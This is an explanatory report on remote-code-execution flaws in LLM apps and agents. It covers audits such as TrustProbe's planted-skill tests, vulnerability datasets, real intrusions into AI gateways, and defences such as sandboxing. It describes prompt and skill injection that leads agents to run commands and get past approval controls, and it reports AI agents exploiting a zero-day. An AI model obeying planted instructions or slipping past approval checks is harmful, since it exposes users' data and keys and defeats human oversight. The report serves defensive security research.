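TrustProbe writes a plausible skill and hides a unique marker in its instructions. If the marker appears in the input to a sensitive function, the text must have come from the skill. TrustProbe also checks that the agent took the path identified in its source code. A flaw counts only if there is separate evidence of harm, such as a changed test file or a file's contents appearing in the conversation.

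The researchers found 104 vulnerabilities across 11 agents, with at least one in each. Of these, 49 were command injections and one was a code injection. The rest let a skill read or change files or send network requests. The agents ran with permissive settings, but eight had approval controls, which applied to 89 of the vulnerabilities. Under the strictest settings the researchers could use, 31 of those 89 (35%) still worked. Some operations never passed through the approval check, and its rules didn't cover others.

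In three agents, using a skill could reduce the number of approvals. Qwen Code, for instance, lets a skill list tools that the agent may use without asking. The skill's author can therefore write a harmful instruction and the permission to carry it out.

Some of these are arguably not vulnerabilities, since people install skills so that agents will follow them, and any malicious program can be expected to be able to do harm once installed. The researchers argue that a sensitive operation should require a check of the skill's text, the user's consent or a record of where the text came from. By that standard, a skill that bypasses an approval setting is a clear failure, while one that runs a command in an agent with no approval system is closer to a risk of installing untrusted software.

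When the researchers pasted the skills' instructions into an ordinary chat message, only 33 of the 104 attacks worked. They attribute the difference to how frameworks present installed skills as procedures to follow. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because the researchers used runs in which the installed skills had already succeeded, then tested the pasted versions in new runs.

The researchers also installed 633 real skills and ran 2,963 tests. In 25% of them, the skill's own text reached a sensitive function along one of the vulnerable paths. This was usually normal behaviour, so an attacker could hide in routine activity. The researchers turned 15 of these skills into working attacks with small edits.

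### Which method works best?

Four of the teams compared their tools with earlier ones, and each found that its own was best. Three of these comparisons included LLMSmith, and the table shows how many known flaws each tool found in those tests.

| Test by the makers of | Known flaws | LLMSmith | AgentFuzz | TaintP2X | TrustProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFuzz | 35 | 10 | 34 | Not tested | Not tested |
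| TaintP2X | 35 | 17 | 7 | 27 | Not tested |
| TrustProbe | 20 | 5 | 0 | Not tested | 20 |

AgentFuzz found 34 of 35 flaws in its developers' test, while LLMSmith found 10. In the TaintP2X test, AgentFuzz found 7 of 35 and LLMSmith found 17. Both results can be correct because the tests used different sets of flaws.

AgentFuzz's makers compared it with LLMSmith on 35 flaws, 34 of which AgentFuzz itself had found. AgentFuzz was therefore almost certain to win, and the test can't measure how many flaws it misses. LLMSmith found ten of the 35 and raised 332 false alarms. Of the 25 it missed, 16 involved sinks it doesn't look for and nine involved indirect calls it couldn't follow.

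TrustProbe had an even greater advantage in its makers' test, because it had discovered all 20 of the flaws itself. AgentFuzz ran for about 57 hours and found none of them, but it sends chat messages and can't install a skill. Only seven of the 20 attacks worked when the researchers delivered them as messages, so even a much better prompt fuzzer might have found few of the flaws. VIPER-MCP had likewise discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers in its makers' test set. It detected 120 of the 130, while two other scanners detected 47 and 35.

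The TaintP2X test is fairer in this respect because its 35 flaws came from earlier research and public reports. But He and colleagues included types of flaw that LLMSmith wasn't designed to find, and neither older tool could analyse every project. The numbers in brackets show how many flaws each tool couldn't analyse.

| Type of flaw | Total | TaintP2X | LLMSmith | AgentFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
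| Code injection | 22 | 18 | 17 | 3 (18) |
| SQL injection | 7 | 4 | 0 (7) | 3 (4) |
| File access | 4 | 4 | 0 (4) | 0 |
| Server-side request forgery | 2 | 1 | 0 (2) | 1 (1) |
| All | 35 | 27 | 17 (13) | 7 (23) |

He and colleagues attribute these gaps to frameworks, languages and types of flaw that a tool doesn't cover. They also report that LLMSmith and AgentFuzz often failed to build and run the necessary test environment automatically. AgentFuzz needs a complete app with a web address that it can send prompts to, but many of the flaws were in libraries such as LangChain and LlamaIndex.

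AgentFuzz found 7 of the 12 flaws it could analyse (58%), and LLMSmith found 17 of 22 (77%), the same percentage as TaintP2X on the full set. The percentages cover different sets of flaws, so they aren't a fair way to rank the tools. A failed set-up matters to someone who wants to scan a project today, but it doesn't show that the search method is poor.

For code injection, the type of flaw most relevant to RCE, TaintP2X found only one more flaw than LLMSmith. Its main advantages were covering more types of flaw and tracking data as well as function calls. The TaintP2X paper doesn't report how many false alarms each tool raised in this test, so developers can't tell how much checking each tool's results would require.

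The tools also missed different flaws. LLMSmith found two of the eight that TaintP2X missed, and AgentFuzz found another two. Together, the three tools found 31 of the 35, which is a good reason to run more than one when possible.

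## How often is the model itself part of the flaw?

The audits looked mainly for flaws that an attacker can reach through a model. Vulnerability databases record flaws of every kind, so researchers have used them to estimate how common each class is. An attacker needs the model to exploit about 1% to 28% of the recorded flaws, depending mainly on whose software the researchers counted.

### Sorting 2,888 records by hand

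Ma and colleagues took the 41 cases behind their five forms of attack from LiLCVE, a dataset they built. They started with 230 open-source components listed on huntr, a platform that pays people to report flaws in AI software. They collected the known flaws in those components from the GitHub Advisory Database, the US National Vulnerability Database and OSV, and had 2,888 records after merging duplicates.

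None of these databases has a standard field for whether an attack needs a model, so the researchers read the descriptions, sample attacks and patches to trace how each attack reached the vulnerable code. Each person reviewed about 100 records a day. The researchers identified 41 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities and 75 LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities. In 20 of the 41 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, the app runs code or an expression that the model supplies.

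The 41 flaws make up 35% of the finished dataset but only 1.4% of the records the researchers started with. The lower figure is hard to apply to LLM-integrated apps because huntr's list includes web servers and general-purpose Python and C++ software, and most web server flaws are unrelated to how an app handles a model's reply.

The count also depends heavily on the definition. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers counted 205 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities among the same 2,888 records, or 7%. They included flaws in which the model was only the target, such as those that let an attacker undermine its safety training. The narrower definition used for the count of 41 excludes them.

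### Why do the estimates differ so much?

The lowest estimate comes from LLMSCBench, a dataset that Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) built from 3,859 Hugging Face apps for *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*. They listed the libraries each app installs, including those that other libraries need, and found 1,229 known vulnerabilities. In the later LiLCVE paper, Ma and colleagues report that only 11 of these (0.9%) needed a model.

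Pillow, a library that opens and edits images, had the most critical flaws in LLMSCBench. Many programs unrelated to language models also use it. The 0.9% therefore mostly reflects how much ordinary software an AI app depends on.

In *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied a narrower set of 529 vulnerabilities in 77 projects that support LLMs directly. They classified 98 (18.5%) as specific to LLMs, but most of these involved model files, prompt templates and other resources. Only 24 of the 529 (4.5%) depended on the model's output. Of those, 11 led to code or command injection, five to SQL injection, four to file manipulation, three to cross-site scripting and one to server-side request forgery.

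The share is much higher among agents. *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, a 2025 conference paper by Shen, Dai and colleagues, examined 221 vulnerabilities in 50 of the most popular open-source agents. The model's output was involved in 62 of them, or 28%. In 52 of these cases, the agent passed the output to a tool without adequate checks. In seven, the output triggered a flaw in a parser, and in three it became a harmful script in a browser.

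The researchers' headline figure is 82 "agent-specific" vulnerabilities (37.1%), but not all of these require a model to exploit. One is in LlamaIndex's code for searching documents stored in a DuckDB database (CVE-2024-11958). The code pasted the search text into an SQL query, so an attacker who could supply that text directly could take control of the host without using a model.

| Dataset | Software covered | Vulnerabilities | Through the model's output or decisions | Share |
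|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSCBench | Every library that Hugging Face apps install | 1,229 | 11 | 0.9% |
| LiLCVE | Components listed on huntr | 2,888 | 41 | 1.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Projects that support LLMs | 529 | 24 | 4.5% |
| Shen and colleagues | Popular agents | 221 | 62 | 28% |

The share rises as the sample narrows to software that acts on a model's replies. The last row is the most relevant to someone assessing an agent with many tools. It doesn't apply to an organisation that only runs an inference server, where most of the known routes to RCE are sockets, model files and memory errors.

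The estimates aren't independent, because several teams relied on the same sources. For example, 348 of the 529 vulnerabilities in Wang and colleagues' dataset came from huntr, as did the components in LiLCVE. Huntr's choice of projects and the flaws its contributors like to look for could affect both results.

### Are there new types of coding mistake?

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, found no new type of coding weakness in 295 GitHub security advisories. GitHub published these notices between January 2025 and January 2026, and the researchers selected them by searching for LLM-related terms. The most common types were all familiar:

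| Weakness | Advisories |
|---|---|
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 24 |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | 22 |
| Command injection (CWE-77) | 22 |
| Operating-system command injection (CWE-78) | 19 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 19 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 18 |

This finding supports the view that the model usually passes an attack to a familiar sink. However, the method could hardly have produced a different answer, because it counted labels that analysts had chosen from the existing CWE catalogue. Analysts might have filed a new kind of mistake under the closest existing label. MITRE's advice against using CWE-1426 for unchecked model output makes this more likely.

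To learn how the attacks worked, the researchers looked beyond these labels. They removed 35 advisories about packages unrelated to LLMs and randomly sampled 100 of the remaining 260. Two people independently assigned each sampled advisory to one or more of the risk categories in OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications. Supply chain applied to 44 advisories, excessive agency (giving a model more autonomy or broader permissions than is safe) to 20, and prompt injection to 18.

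The supply-chain category covers ordinary flaws in the libraries, plugins and services that an app depends on, as well as malicious packages, so the 44% doesn't show how often attackers planted such packages. The category describes where the flaw is, while prompt injection describes how the attack begins, so the same advisory can belong to both, as six did.

Thirty-seven advisories had more than one label. Seven combined prompt injection, excessive agency and improper output handling (the careless use of a model's reply). In one of these seven, an attacker's prompt influenced a tool's arguments, the software failed to check them, and the tool passed them to a function that executed commands.

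The 18 prompt injections are a reasonable low estimate of how many of the 100 attacks went through the model. A higher estimate is about 29, the number of advisories with at least one of the three labels in that combination, after allowing for overlaps. Both figures are rough because OWASP didn't design the categories to measure this. The lower estimate falls between the results for LLM projects and for agents, and the higher one is about the same as the result for agents.

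### Does rare mean unimportant?

Flaws that need a model are a minority in every dataset, but they are often severe. In LiLCVE, 21 of the 41 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities (51.2%) are rated critical, compared with about 18% of the vulnerabilities with severity scores in LLMSCBench and about 20% of those in the GitHub advisories.

The difference in severity between the two classes within LiLCVE is less clear. Ma and colleagues give one figure in their abstract and a different one in the body of the paper, so neither is reliable enough to use.

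The high scores probably have more to do with the sink than with the model. Almost half of the 41 flaws let an attacker run code or evaluate an expression, and such flaws usually score high with or without a model. In the agents that Shen and colleagues studied, code injection vulnerabilities averaged 9.24, compared with 7.89 for all vulnerabilities. In the earlier version of LiLCVE, which included many flaws of other types, only 23.4% were rated critical.

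A severity score also doesn't measure how likely an attack is to succeed. The likelihood can depend on the model, as in the TicketOracle tests, but a flaw in a framework normally has one score for all the models people use with it.

The number of flaws also does not show how many machines are at risk. Wang and colleagues examined 63,243 LLM services on the public internet and found that 45.6% had at least one known vulnerability that an attacker could exploit remotely. Three programs, Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify, accounted for more than 90% of the vulnerable services, so one flaw in a popular program can put more machines at risk than dozens in programs that few people run.

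LLM-ecosystem flaws deserve attention because they are more common in the records and attackers can exploit them without manipulating the model's output. LLM-in-the-loop flaws also deserve attention because they are concentrated in apps that run code or use powerful tools, where one successful attack can give the attacker control of the whole server.

### Which flaws never reach a database?

All these datasets are based on open-source software, so they leave out most of the code that companies write for their own apps, which is often where a developer connects a model's reply to a sink. The spreadsheet app's call to `exec`, for example, would be in the company's private code, and a flaw there might never receive a CVE.

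Developers may also disagree that a flaw exists. Shen and colleagues found ten cases in which developers acknowledged a risk but did nothing about it, most of which involved passing model output to a tool. A LlamaIndex developer argued that a feature that turns text into SQL will always have exploits, and that reports of them generally don't qualify for a reward or a CVE. The researchers also searched GitHub's public issue pages because some developers fix flaws without publishing an advisory.

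*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examines the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. It classifies 39% of the vendors as restrictive, meaning they reject reports about AI flaws or have no reporting channel. Another 44% don't mention such reports in their policies.

These gaps probably make LLM-in-the-loop flaws look rarer than they are, but other gaps affect the count of ordinary software flaws. CVE Program guidance advises against assigning an identifier when the only vulnerable installations are unsupported or have no real security relevance. That could exclude some flaws in internal sockets, which maintainers often say nobody should expose. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) also argues that discussion of MCP has concentrated on prompt injection and malicious tools and paid less attention to ordinary flaws in the software. If researchers look for ordinary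 flaws less often, they will report fewer.

### Why can't a search separate the two classes?

A GitHub advisory lists the affected package and versions, the severity and the type of weakness. It has no field for whether the attack needs a model, so Shifat and colleagues had to read the text of each advisory in their sample. Shen and colleagues found that some CWE labels, which record the type of weakness, were missing or wrong. One code injection flaw (CVE-2024-23752) was labelled as missing authorisation.

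The CWE label for prompt injection, CWE-1427, helps only a little in finding flaws that involve the model. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2024) dates the entry to 2024, so analysts couldn't have used it when they first published older records. A more recent example is CVE-2026-78379, a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* explains that a crafted prompt could make an agent run Python on its host without the required human approval. But a search for CWE-1427 would miss the Langroid and Semantic Kernel flaws, which are listed under CWE-94.

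Minutes of a CVE Board meeting describe a draft guide to when flaws such as prompt injection and unsafe model loading should receive CVE identifiers. The working group that wrote the guide stressed that most problems arise in applications, not in the models themselves. At a July 2026 forum on using AI to discover vulnerabilities, participants supported more work on data standards but reached no clear consensus on broader changes, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026).

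A Cisco engineer counted 27.9% more CVEs in early 2026 than in the same period of 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Most of the records in these datasets predate that increase.

A single project can also dominate the totals. The agent OpenClaw had 602 published advisories between 31 January and 15 May 2026, according to *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026). That is twice as many as Shifat and colleagues found across all LLM-related projects in about a year. If the two sets were combined, OpenClaw would account for about two thirds of the advisories.

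*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) covers the first 470 of these advisories and places only 11 (2.3%) in the agent's context window, the text that the model reads. The analysis sorts flaws by the part of the software they affect, so this figure isn't the share of attacks that need the model. An attacker might still use a prompt to reach a flaw in another part, such as the code that decides which commands the agent may run.

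## What can an intruder do, and what have attackers done?

An intruder who runs code on an AI service can usually steal its keys, read its users' data and change the answers they receive. In the break-ins that investigators have described in detail, attackers mostly stole keys and used the hardware to mine cryptocurrency. They generally got in through flaws in the web software, not by manipulating a model.

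### What does each machine give an intruder?

Keys are the easiest things to steal from an app server. Liu and colleagues note that most apps keep their OpenAI key in the server's environment variables, which a single command can display. The source code may also contain the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The prompt can reveal confidential material, and it shows an attacker which rules the model is supposed to follow.

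The intruder can also read any files and conversations that the app can read. In the spreadsheet app, that includes every visitor's uploads. The intruder can install a backdoor, a hidden program that lets them return after the developers fix the original flaw. They can also check which version of the Linux kernel the server runs and look for a known flaw that would give them root access.

A gateway holds keys for several providers and may have its own permissions in the organisation's cloud account. In Wiz's tests, an exposed LiteLLM gateway could give an intruder cloud access as well as provider keys, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026).

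An inference server holds the model's weights and the conversations in progress. The weights are worth little to a thief if anyone can download them, but some organisations have spent heavily on training their own models.

An intruder can gain even more from software that manages a group of inference servers, such as GPUStack, which runs vLLM or SGLang on several GPU machines. Cornelißen (2026), in *GPUStack-Lücke macht Angreifer zum Admin*, explains that GPUStack treated any request from its own machine as coming from the administrator. Operators often install a proxy on that machine to forward requests from the internet, which made those requests look local. An attacker could then read the secrets of the other machines and of cloud providers, run code, and create permanent API keys that work from anywhere. Version 2.2.0 fixes the flaw, but operators who update should also look for keys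 that an intruder may have left behind.

### Can an intruder affect other users?

An intruder who can edit the app's code can attack everyone who uses it. Some apps ask each visitor for their own API key, so that the developer doesn't have to pay for the model. In simplified form, such an app might contain these lines:

```python
client = ModelClient(api_key=form["key"])
answer = client.ask(form["question"])
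show(answer)
```

The visitor's key passes through the first line as plain text, and the answer passes through the last line. Encryption protects both on the way to and from the server, but the program has to read them unencrypted, so anyone who can edit this file can copy the key or replace the answer.

Liu and colleagues demonstrated both attacks, using local copies of apps to avoid disturbing real users. In the first, they edited the main file of an app that described CSV files so that the app replied "I don't know!" instead. A real attacker could insert false information or a link to a malicious site. In the second, they changed an app to record each API key that a user entered and send it to the attacker. The app otherwise worked normally, so the victim had no reason to be suspicious.

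They also showed how an altered app could tell users to download a file containing a "secret token" before continuing. In a real attack, the file would be malware, and users might open it because they already trust the site.

A visitor who gains RCE can change every user's conversation, whereas one who only misleads the chatbot with a prompt usually affects just their own.

### Why doesn't a container prevent this?

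Putting the whole app in a container can protect the host and other programs on it, but an intruder can still attack the app's users without leaving the container, because the file the intruder would edit, the users' keys and the answers are all inside. To protect users, the developer would have to run generated code somewhere separate from the app.

Attackers used a similar method against RAGFlow, an open-source program for answering questions from a collection of documents. Microsoft (2026) described this break-in and two others on 26 August. The attackers first got the server to fetch an outside address, probably to test what they could make it do. Several days later, they ran code inside RAGFlow's container.

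The attackers added a hook to RAGFlow, a piece of code that ran whenever someone entered the settings for a model provider. The hook copied the API key, the model's name and other details and sent them to the attackers. If this failed, the hook suppressed the error so that RAGFlow would carry on as usual. The attackers also changed RAGFlow's start-up files to load the hook, so it could survive a restart if the altered files did.

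An operator can also deliberately give a container access to the system outside it. In another of Microsoft's cases, the container running Kestra, a workflow automation program, had access to Docker's control socket, which lets a program inspect and manage other containers. The attackers probably got in by bypassing Kestra's login (CVE-2026-49869) and creating a workflow that ran their commands. They used the socket to read the other containers' environment variables, where operators often store passwords and cloud keys. They also installed a cryptocurrency miner.

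### What did attackers do to a LiteLLM gateway?

Microsoft's most detailed account concerns a LiteLLM gateway. The attackers probably combined the LiteLLM and Starlette flaws described earlier, which let a stranger run commands without a key. Microsoft divides what followed into six stages:

1. **Stealing keys:** the attackers searched the gateway's environment variables for provider keys, the master key and the database password. Their script had three ways to send out the results, in case the server lacked a tool or blocked a connection.
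2. **Installing programs:** they downloaded programs disguised as ordinary Linux services.
3. **Exploring the server:** they checked their permissions and searched for other attackers' mining software.
4. **Preparing to mine:** they adjusted the processor for mining and deleted scheduled tasks belonging to rival miners.
5. **Copying the database:** they used the stolen password to copy the gateway's model settings and its virtual keys, which a gateway issues to its own users.
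6. **Staying in:** they added their own login key to a service account and set their programs to restart.

The database was a separate service in Microsoft's cloud, so the attackers reached a second system without exploiting another flaw. An operator who only replaced the provider keys would have left the attackers with the virtual keys and a way back in.

These three cases don't show how common such attacks are. Decoy servers that Wiz ran for 90 days attracted sustained attacks on LiteLLM, Langflow, Flowise, MCP servers and other AI software, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026). The attackers stole credentials, mined cryptocurrency and ran commands, much like those in Microsoft's cases.

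### Can an update contain the attack?

In 2026, attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, so they didn't have to find a vulnerable gateway. *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Markovic, 2026) reports that version 1.107.0 contained malware that stole cloud logins, developers' secrets and AI keys. That version was available in October from Docker and PyPI, the main registry of Python packages.

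The earlier attack could affect programs that didn't use LiteLLM. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that version 1.82.8 installed a file that ran every time Python started. The file collected keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft Azure, along with credentials for Amazon's and Google's cloud services, then encrypted them and sent them to the attackers.

The malicious October release has a higher version number than any of the LiteLLM fixes described earlier, so operators who chose the newest release to avoid known flaws could have installed the malware. Anyone who ran either malicious version needs to replace the credentials it could reach, because removing the package doesn't invalidate stolen keys.

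### Why did CISA give agencies three days to fix Ray?

On 17 August 2026, CISA announced that attackers were exploiting Ray through its users' browsers (CVE-2025-62593). It gave federal agencies until 20 August to update Ray or stop using it, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. CISA gave no details of the attacks, so the number of victims and the attackers' aims are unknown.

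Short deadlines like the one for Ray also apply to other flaws. University of Georgia's *CISA Tells US Agencies to Fix Security Bugs* describes a new directive that allows as little as three days to fix some flaws, because AI can help attackers find and exploit them faster. SC Media notes that the Ray flaw became public in November 2025, nine months before CISA's announcement.

In March 2024, Oligo Security described a campaign it called ShadowRay, which had begun by September 2023. The attackers submitted jobs to Ray clusters that operators had left open to the internet. They used an interface that requires no login, which Ray's developers don't regard as a flaw. The attackers mined cryptocurrency and stole passwords and keys. In November 2025, Oligo Security reported a second campaign, in which the attackers used compromised clusters to find and infect others.

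Both campaigns relied on clusters that anyone could reach, unlike the browser attack in CISA's announcement.

### What other AI software has CISA listed?

CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* records flaws that attackers have used in real attacks. Its deadlines apply to US federal civilian agencies, but other organisations can use it to decide what to fix first. These 2026 entries involve software for building or running AI services, or software those services depend on:

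| Date listed | Software | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Langflow (CVE-2026-33017) | Builds apps from components |
| 21 May | Langflow (CVE-2025-34291) | Builds apps from components |
| 4 August | Langflow (CVE-2026-9198) | Builds apps from components |
| 17 August | Ray (CVE-2025-62593) | Spreads Python programs over many machines |
| 17–23 August | MLflow | Tracks machine-learning experiments and models |
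| By 4 September | LiteLLM, Kestra and Starlette | Gateway, workflow engine and web library |
| 9 November | GPUStack (CVE-2026-102895) | Manages inference servers |
| 18 November | LiteLLM (CVE-2026-40217) | Gateway |
| 23 November | MONAI Label (CVE-2026-133968) | Helps people label medical images |

Langflow appears three times. The March entry is the flaw in public flows described earlier. IoT OT Security News' *CISA KEV 警告 26/06/09* (2026) identifies the May entry as a failure to check where requests come from. MITRE's *CVE-2026-9198* (2026) gives the date of the August entry, a code injection flaw. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* says a stranger could use this flaw to take over a default installation of any version from 1.0.0 to 1.10.0. Attackers had also exploited Langflow's code checker in 2025.

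TWCERT/CC's *8/17至8/23 Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog(KEV)週報* (2026) reports the MLflow listing. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports the three early September listings, and 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log* records the November listings.

CISA gave agencies three days to fix GPUStack (Lee, *Weekly Security Brief*, 2026) but two weeks to fix the November flaw in LiteLLM (Networks Asia, *Weekly Security Brief*, 2026).

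The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reports that AI agents used the MONAI Label flaw to gain a command line as root, although MONAI Label itself isn't built around a language model. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning that attackers exploited it before the software's developers had a fix. Microsoft noticed that some of the code in its three cases was unusually tidy and well commented, which can be a sign of AI assistance, but it drew no conclusion about who or what had written it.

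The table contains 11 of the 324 flaws that CISA added to its catalog of exploited flaws between January and 27 November, or about 3%. Cisco's products alone accounted for 22, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). AI software therefore accounts for a small share of the flaws added. An entry doesn't show how many victims there were, so AI software's share of attacks may be different.

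### Has prompt injection led to a real break-in?

Researchers have used prompts to run code on live servers. Liu and colleagues did so on 16 public apps in 2023. There is much less evidence of criminals doing the same.

In the LiteLLM and Kestra cases, Microsoft assesses that the attackers sent requests directly to the web software. An attacker can also exploit the listed flaws in Langflow, Ray and GPUStack without involving a model.

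In the RAGFlow case, Microsoft couldn't determine which flaw had let the attackers run code, because several vulnerable functions run in the same process and Microsoft's monitoring couldn't distinguish between them. The possibilities include two template injections, a flaw that lets an attacker overwrite files, and an escape from the sandbox for generated code. Microsoft's account contains no evidence of a prompt injection but doesn't rule one out.

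Wiz's decoy servers recorded attempts at "blind" prompt injection, in which the attacker can't see the model's reply. These attempts don't show that the method has given attackers control of a real service.

The malicious package that Tom's Hardware linked to the llms.txt research comes closer, but it wasn't an ordinary prompt injection or an attack on a public web app.

CISA's catalogue would probably miss many prompt attacks even if they were common, because it lists only flaws with CVE identifiers, and flaws in companies' private code may never receive one.

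### Why does OWASP rank prompt injection first?

OWASP published its latest list of risks for LLM applications on 4 August 2026, and practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten if OWASP had used only the number of recorded incidents. By contrast, practitioners' concern about the second risk, disclosure of sensitive information, closely matched the evidence from incidents.

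The number of recorded attacks, R, depends on three things:

R = N × s × d,

where N is the number of attempts, s is the share that succeed, and d is the share of successes that someone detects and makes public. A low R could mean that any of the three is low.

OWASP's explanation is that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible for companies with large security teams and resistant models, but less convincing for smaller apps, since in 2023 Liu and colleagues ran system commands on 80% of the apps that clearly executed code. Some newer models also complied with most of the attacks on TicketOracle.

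Another explanation is that such attacks are rare, which would make N low. An attacker who wants keys or computing power has easier options. A flaw in LiteLLM or Langflow usually works the same way on every vulnerable copy, so a program can scan the internet for copies and attack them automatically. A prompt, by contrast, may need changes for each app and model, and can fail even after it has worked once. The known break-ins fit this explanation well, because the attackers got keys and mining hardware without a prompt.

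Poor detection (a low d) could also hide successful attacks. In Microsoft's LiteLLM case, the gateway started a command line, which is unusual for a gateway. The spreadsheet app, however, runs new Python for almost every question, so a malicious script might not stand out. The request that produced the script could be an ordinary English sentence, which an investigator might not find unless the app had saved its prompts.

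The rarity explanation has the most direct support for large, automated attacks, whose methods are well documented. It has less support for attacks aimed at one company's data. Cryptocurrency mining uses so much processing power that an operator may notice it, but a prompt that copies a single customer's spreadsheet could leave almost no trace.

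## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

The most dependable defences still work when an attacker controls every word of the model's reply. A developer can remove the step that executes replies as code, or run the code where it can't reach anything valuable. Flaws in the surrounding software need ordinary measures such as requiring logins and installing updates. Instructions to the model are the easiest defence to add, but they fail whenever the model doesn't follow them.

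### Replacing free code with fixed operations

The spreadsheet app runs Python because its visitors might ask anything. If most of them want averages, totals and maximums, the developers can write those calculations in advance and let the model choose one. The model would name an operation and a column in JSON, and the app would handle the reply like this:

```python
OPERATIONS = {"mean": pd.Series.mean, "sum": pd.Series.sum, "max": pd.Series.max}

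request = json.loads(reply)
operation = OPERATIONS[request["operation"]]
column = request["column"]
if column not in table.columns:
    raise ValueError("Unknown column")
show(operation(table[column]))
```

An attacker who controls `reply` can pick the wrong calculation or column, but nothing here evaluates the reply as Python. An operation that isn't on the list only causes an error. This approach is less flexible, because a visitor who wants the average without outliers has to wait until a developer adds that operation.

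Many tools need more open arguments, such as a city or a file name. Giving each argument a type helps with numbers and dates, but it wouldn't have caught the malicious "city" in the Semantic Kernel attack, which was valid text. The safe version compares the city with each hotel's record and never pastes it into code. A tool that manages cloud services can start one fixed program and pass it each argument separately. No command line then interprets the text, so an attacker can't attach a second command.

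For the ticket assistant, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian suggest that the model supply only an event's identifier and the app build the web address itself. They consider checks in the app's logic the most important protection, because these don't depend on the model's compliance.

Databases are harder to protect because parameterised queries help little when the model writes the query. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend a read-only database account, a list of permitted tables, and a check that parses each query and rejects destructive operations. A read-only account can still read other customers' records, so developers also have to limit which rows it can access.

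### Confining code that has to run

Some apps need to run arbitrary code. They can run it in the visitor's browser with Pyodide, as two apps in the 2023 audit did. Liu and colleagues write that this "fundamentally resolves" the RCE flaw, but Pyodide supports a limited number of libraries, and the first visit can be very slow.

*Pluot* (2026) puts the current Pyodide download at 6.4 MB, plus more for each library, and cites the Pyodide developers' estimate that code runs three to five times slower than in ordinary Python. Nobody would notice the difference when averaging one column, but it could rule out a large statistical analysis.

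Pyodide also doesn't fully protect against planted instructions. If a supplier's spreadsheet contains them, the resulting code runs in the browser of the employee who uploaded the file. Pyodide can call the page's JavaScript, so the code might be able to use that employee's session. Developers can prevent this by running Pyodide in a frame that the browser treats as a separate website.

If the code has to run on a server, developers can choose among several levels of isolation. These differ mainly in how the code reaches the kernel, the core of the operating system, which opens files and network connections for programs.

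- **Containers** give code its own view of files and processes, but every container on a machine uses the same kernel. A kernel flaw can therefore let code escape.
- **gVisor** adds a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program. It intercepts the code's requests and controls which resources on the host they can reach.
- **Small virtual machines**, such as those that Firecracker creates, give the code a kernel of its own on simulated hardware.

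Even virtual machines share a processor when they run on the same hardware. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which one processor attack leaked data between Firecracker virtual machines. Such an attack can expose secrets on shared hardware, but it doesn't let the attacker run code on the host.

Developers can also restrict an ordinary process. Liu and colleagues suggest using Linux's seccomp, which limits the requests a process can make to the kernel, and setrlimit, which caps resources such as memory and processor time. Neither needs a separate system image, but the process still uses the host's kernel.

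### What does isolation cost?

Recent measurements suggest that users would notice little delay from a sandbox in most apps, because the model is the slowest part. In tests of the agent OpenClaw with GPT-6.1 Sol, *Airlock* (2026) found that model calls took over 70% of the time between a request and its answer. If an answer takes ten seconds and the model takes seven of them, a sandbox that slows everything else by 20% adds 0.6 seconds.

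*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment in which gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to reply. Reading files in sequence was about 20 to 40% slower. The slower reads didn't matter there because the agents rarely had to wait for files, but an app that scans large spreadsheets might be noticeably slower.

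Sandboxing is less suited to very short jobs. *Sandlock* (2026) notes that containers and small virtual machines were designed for long-running services, and that setting one up can take disproportionate work for a 50-millisecond Python run. Keeping sandboxes ready avoids the wait but uses memory. *TideSand* (2026) notes that an agent's sandbox uses the processor in bursts but holds its memory between them.

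Containers can need little memory. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), each container used about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at its peak, so 512 of them took up about 5% of a server with 2 TB of memory. That server is unusually large, though, and 40 containers at peak use would fill the memory of a server with 8 GB.

Isolation can also break software. *SideKernel* (2026) compared five sandboxes for coding agents on Macs using 23 tests of what a developer might need to do. Two passed 19 and the other three passed 12. SideKernel's own sandbox was one of the top two, and the five were designed for different uses, so the scores are a poor way to rank them. But they show why a developer might be tempted to switch a sandbox off.

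### Keeping secrets and the network out of reach

A sandbox protects only what is outside it. If the developers copy the app's environment variables into the sandbox, an attacker can read the provider keys without escaping it. The spreadsheet app's sandbox needs only one visitor's table. Each visitor should also get a new sandbox, since code left by one visitor could otherwise read the next visitor's data.

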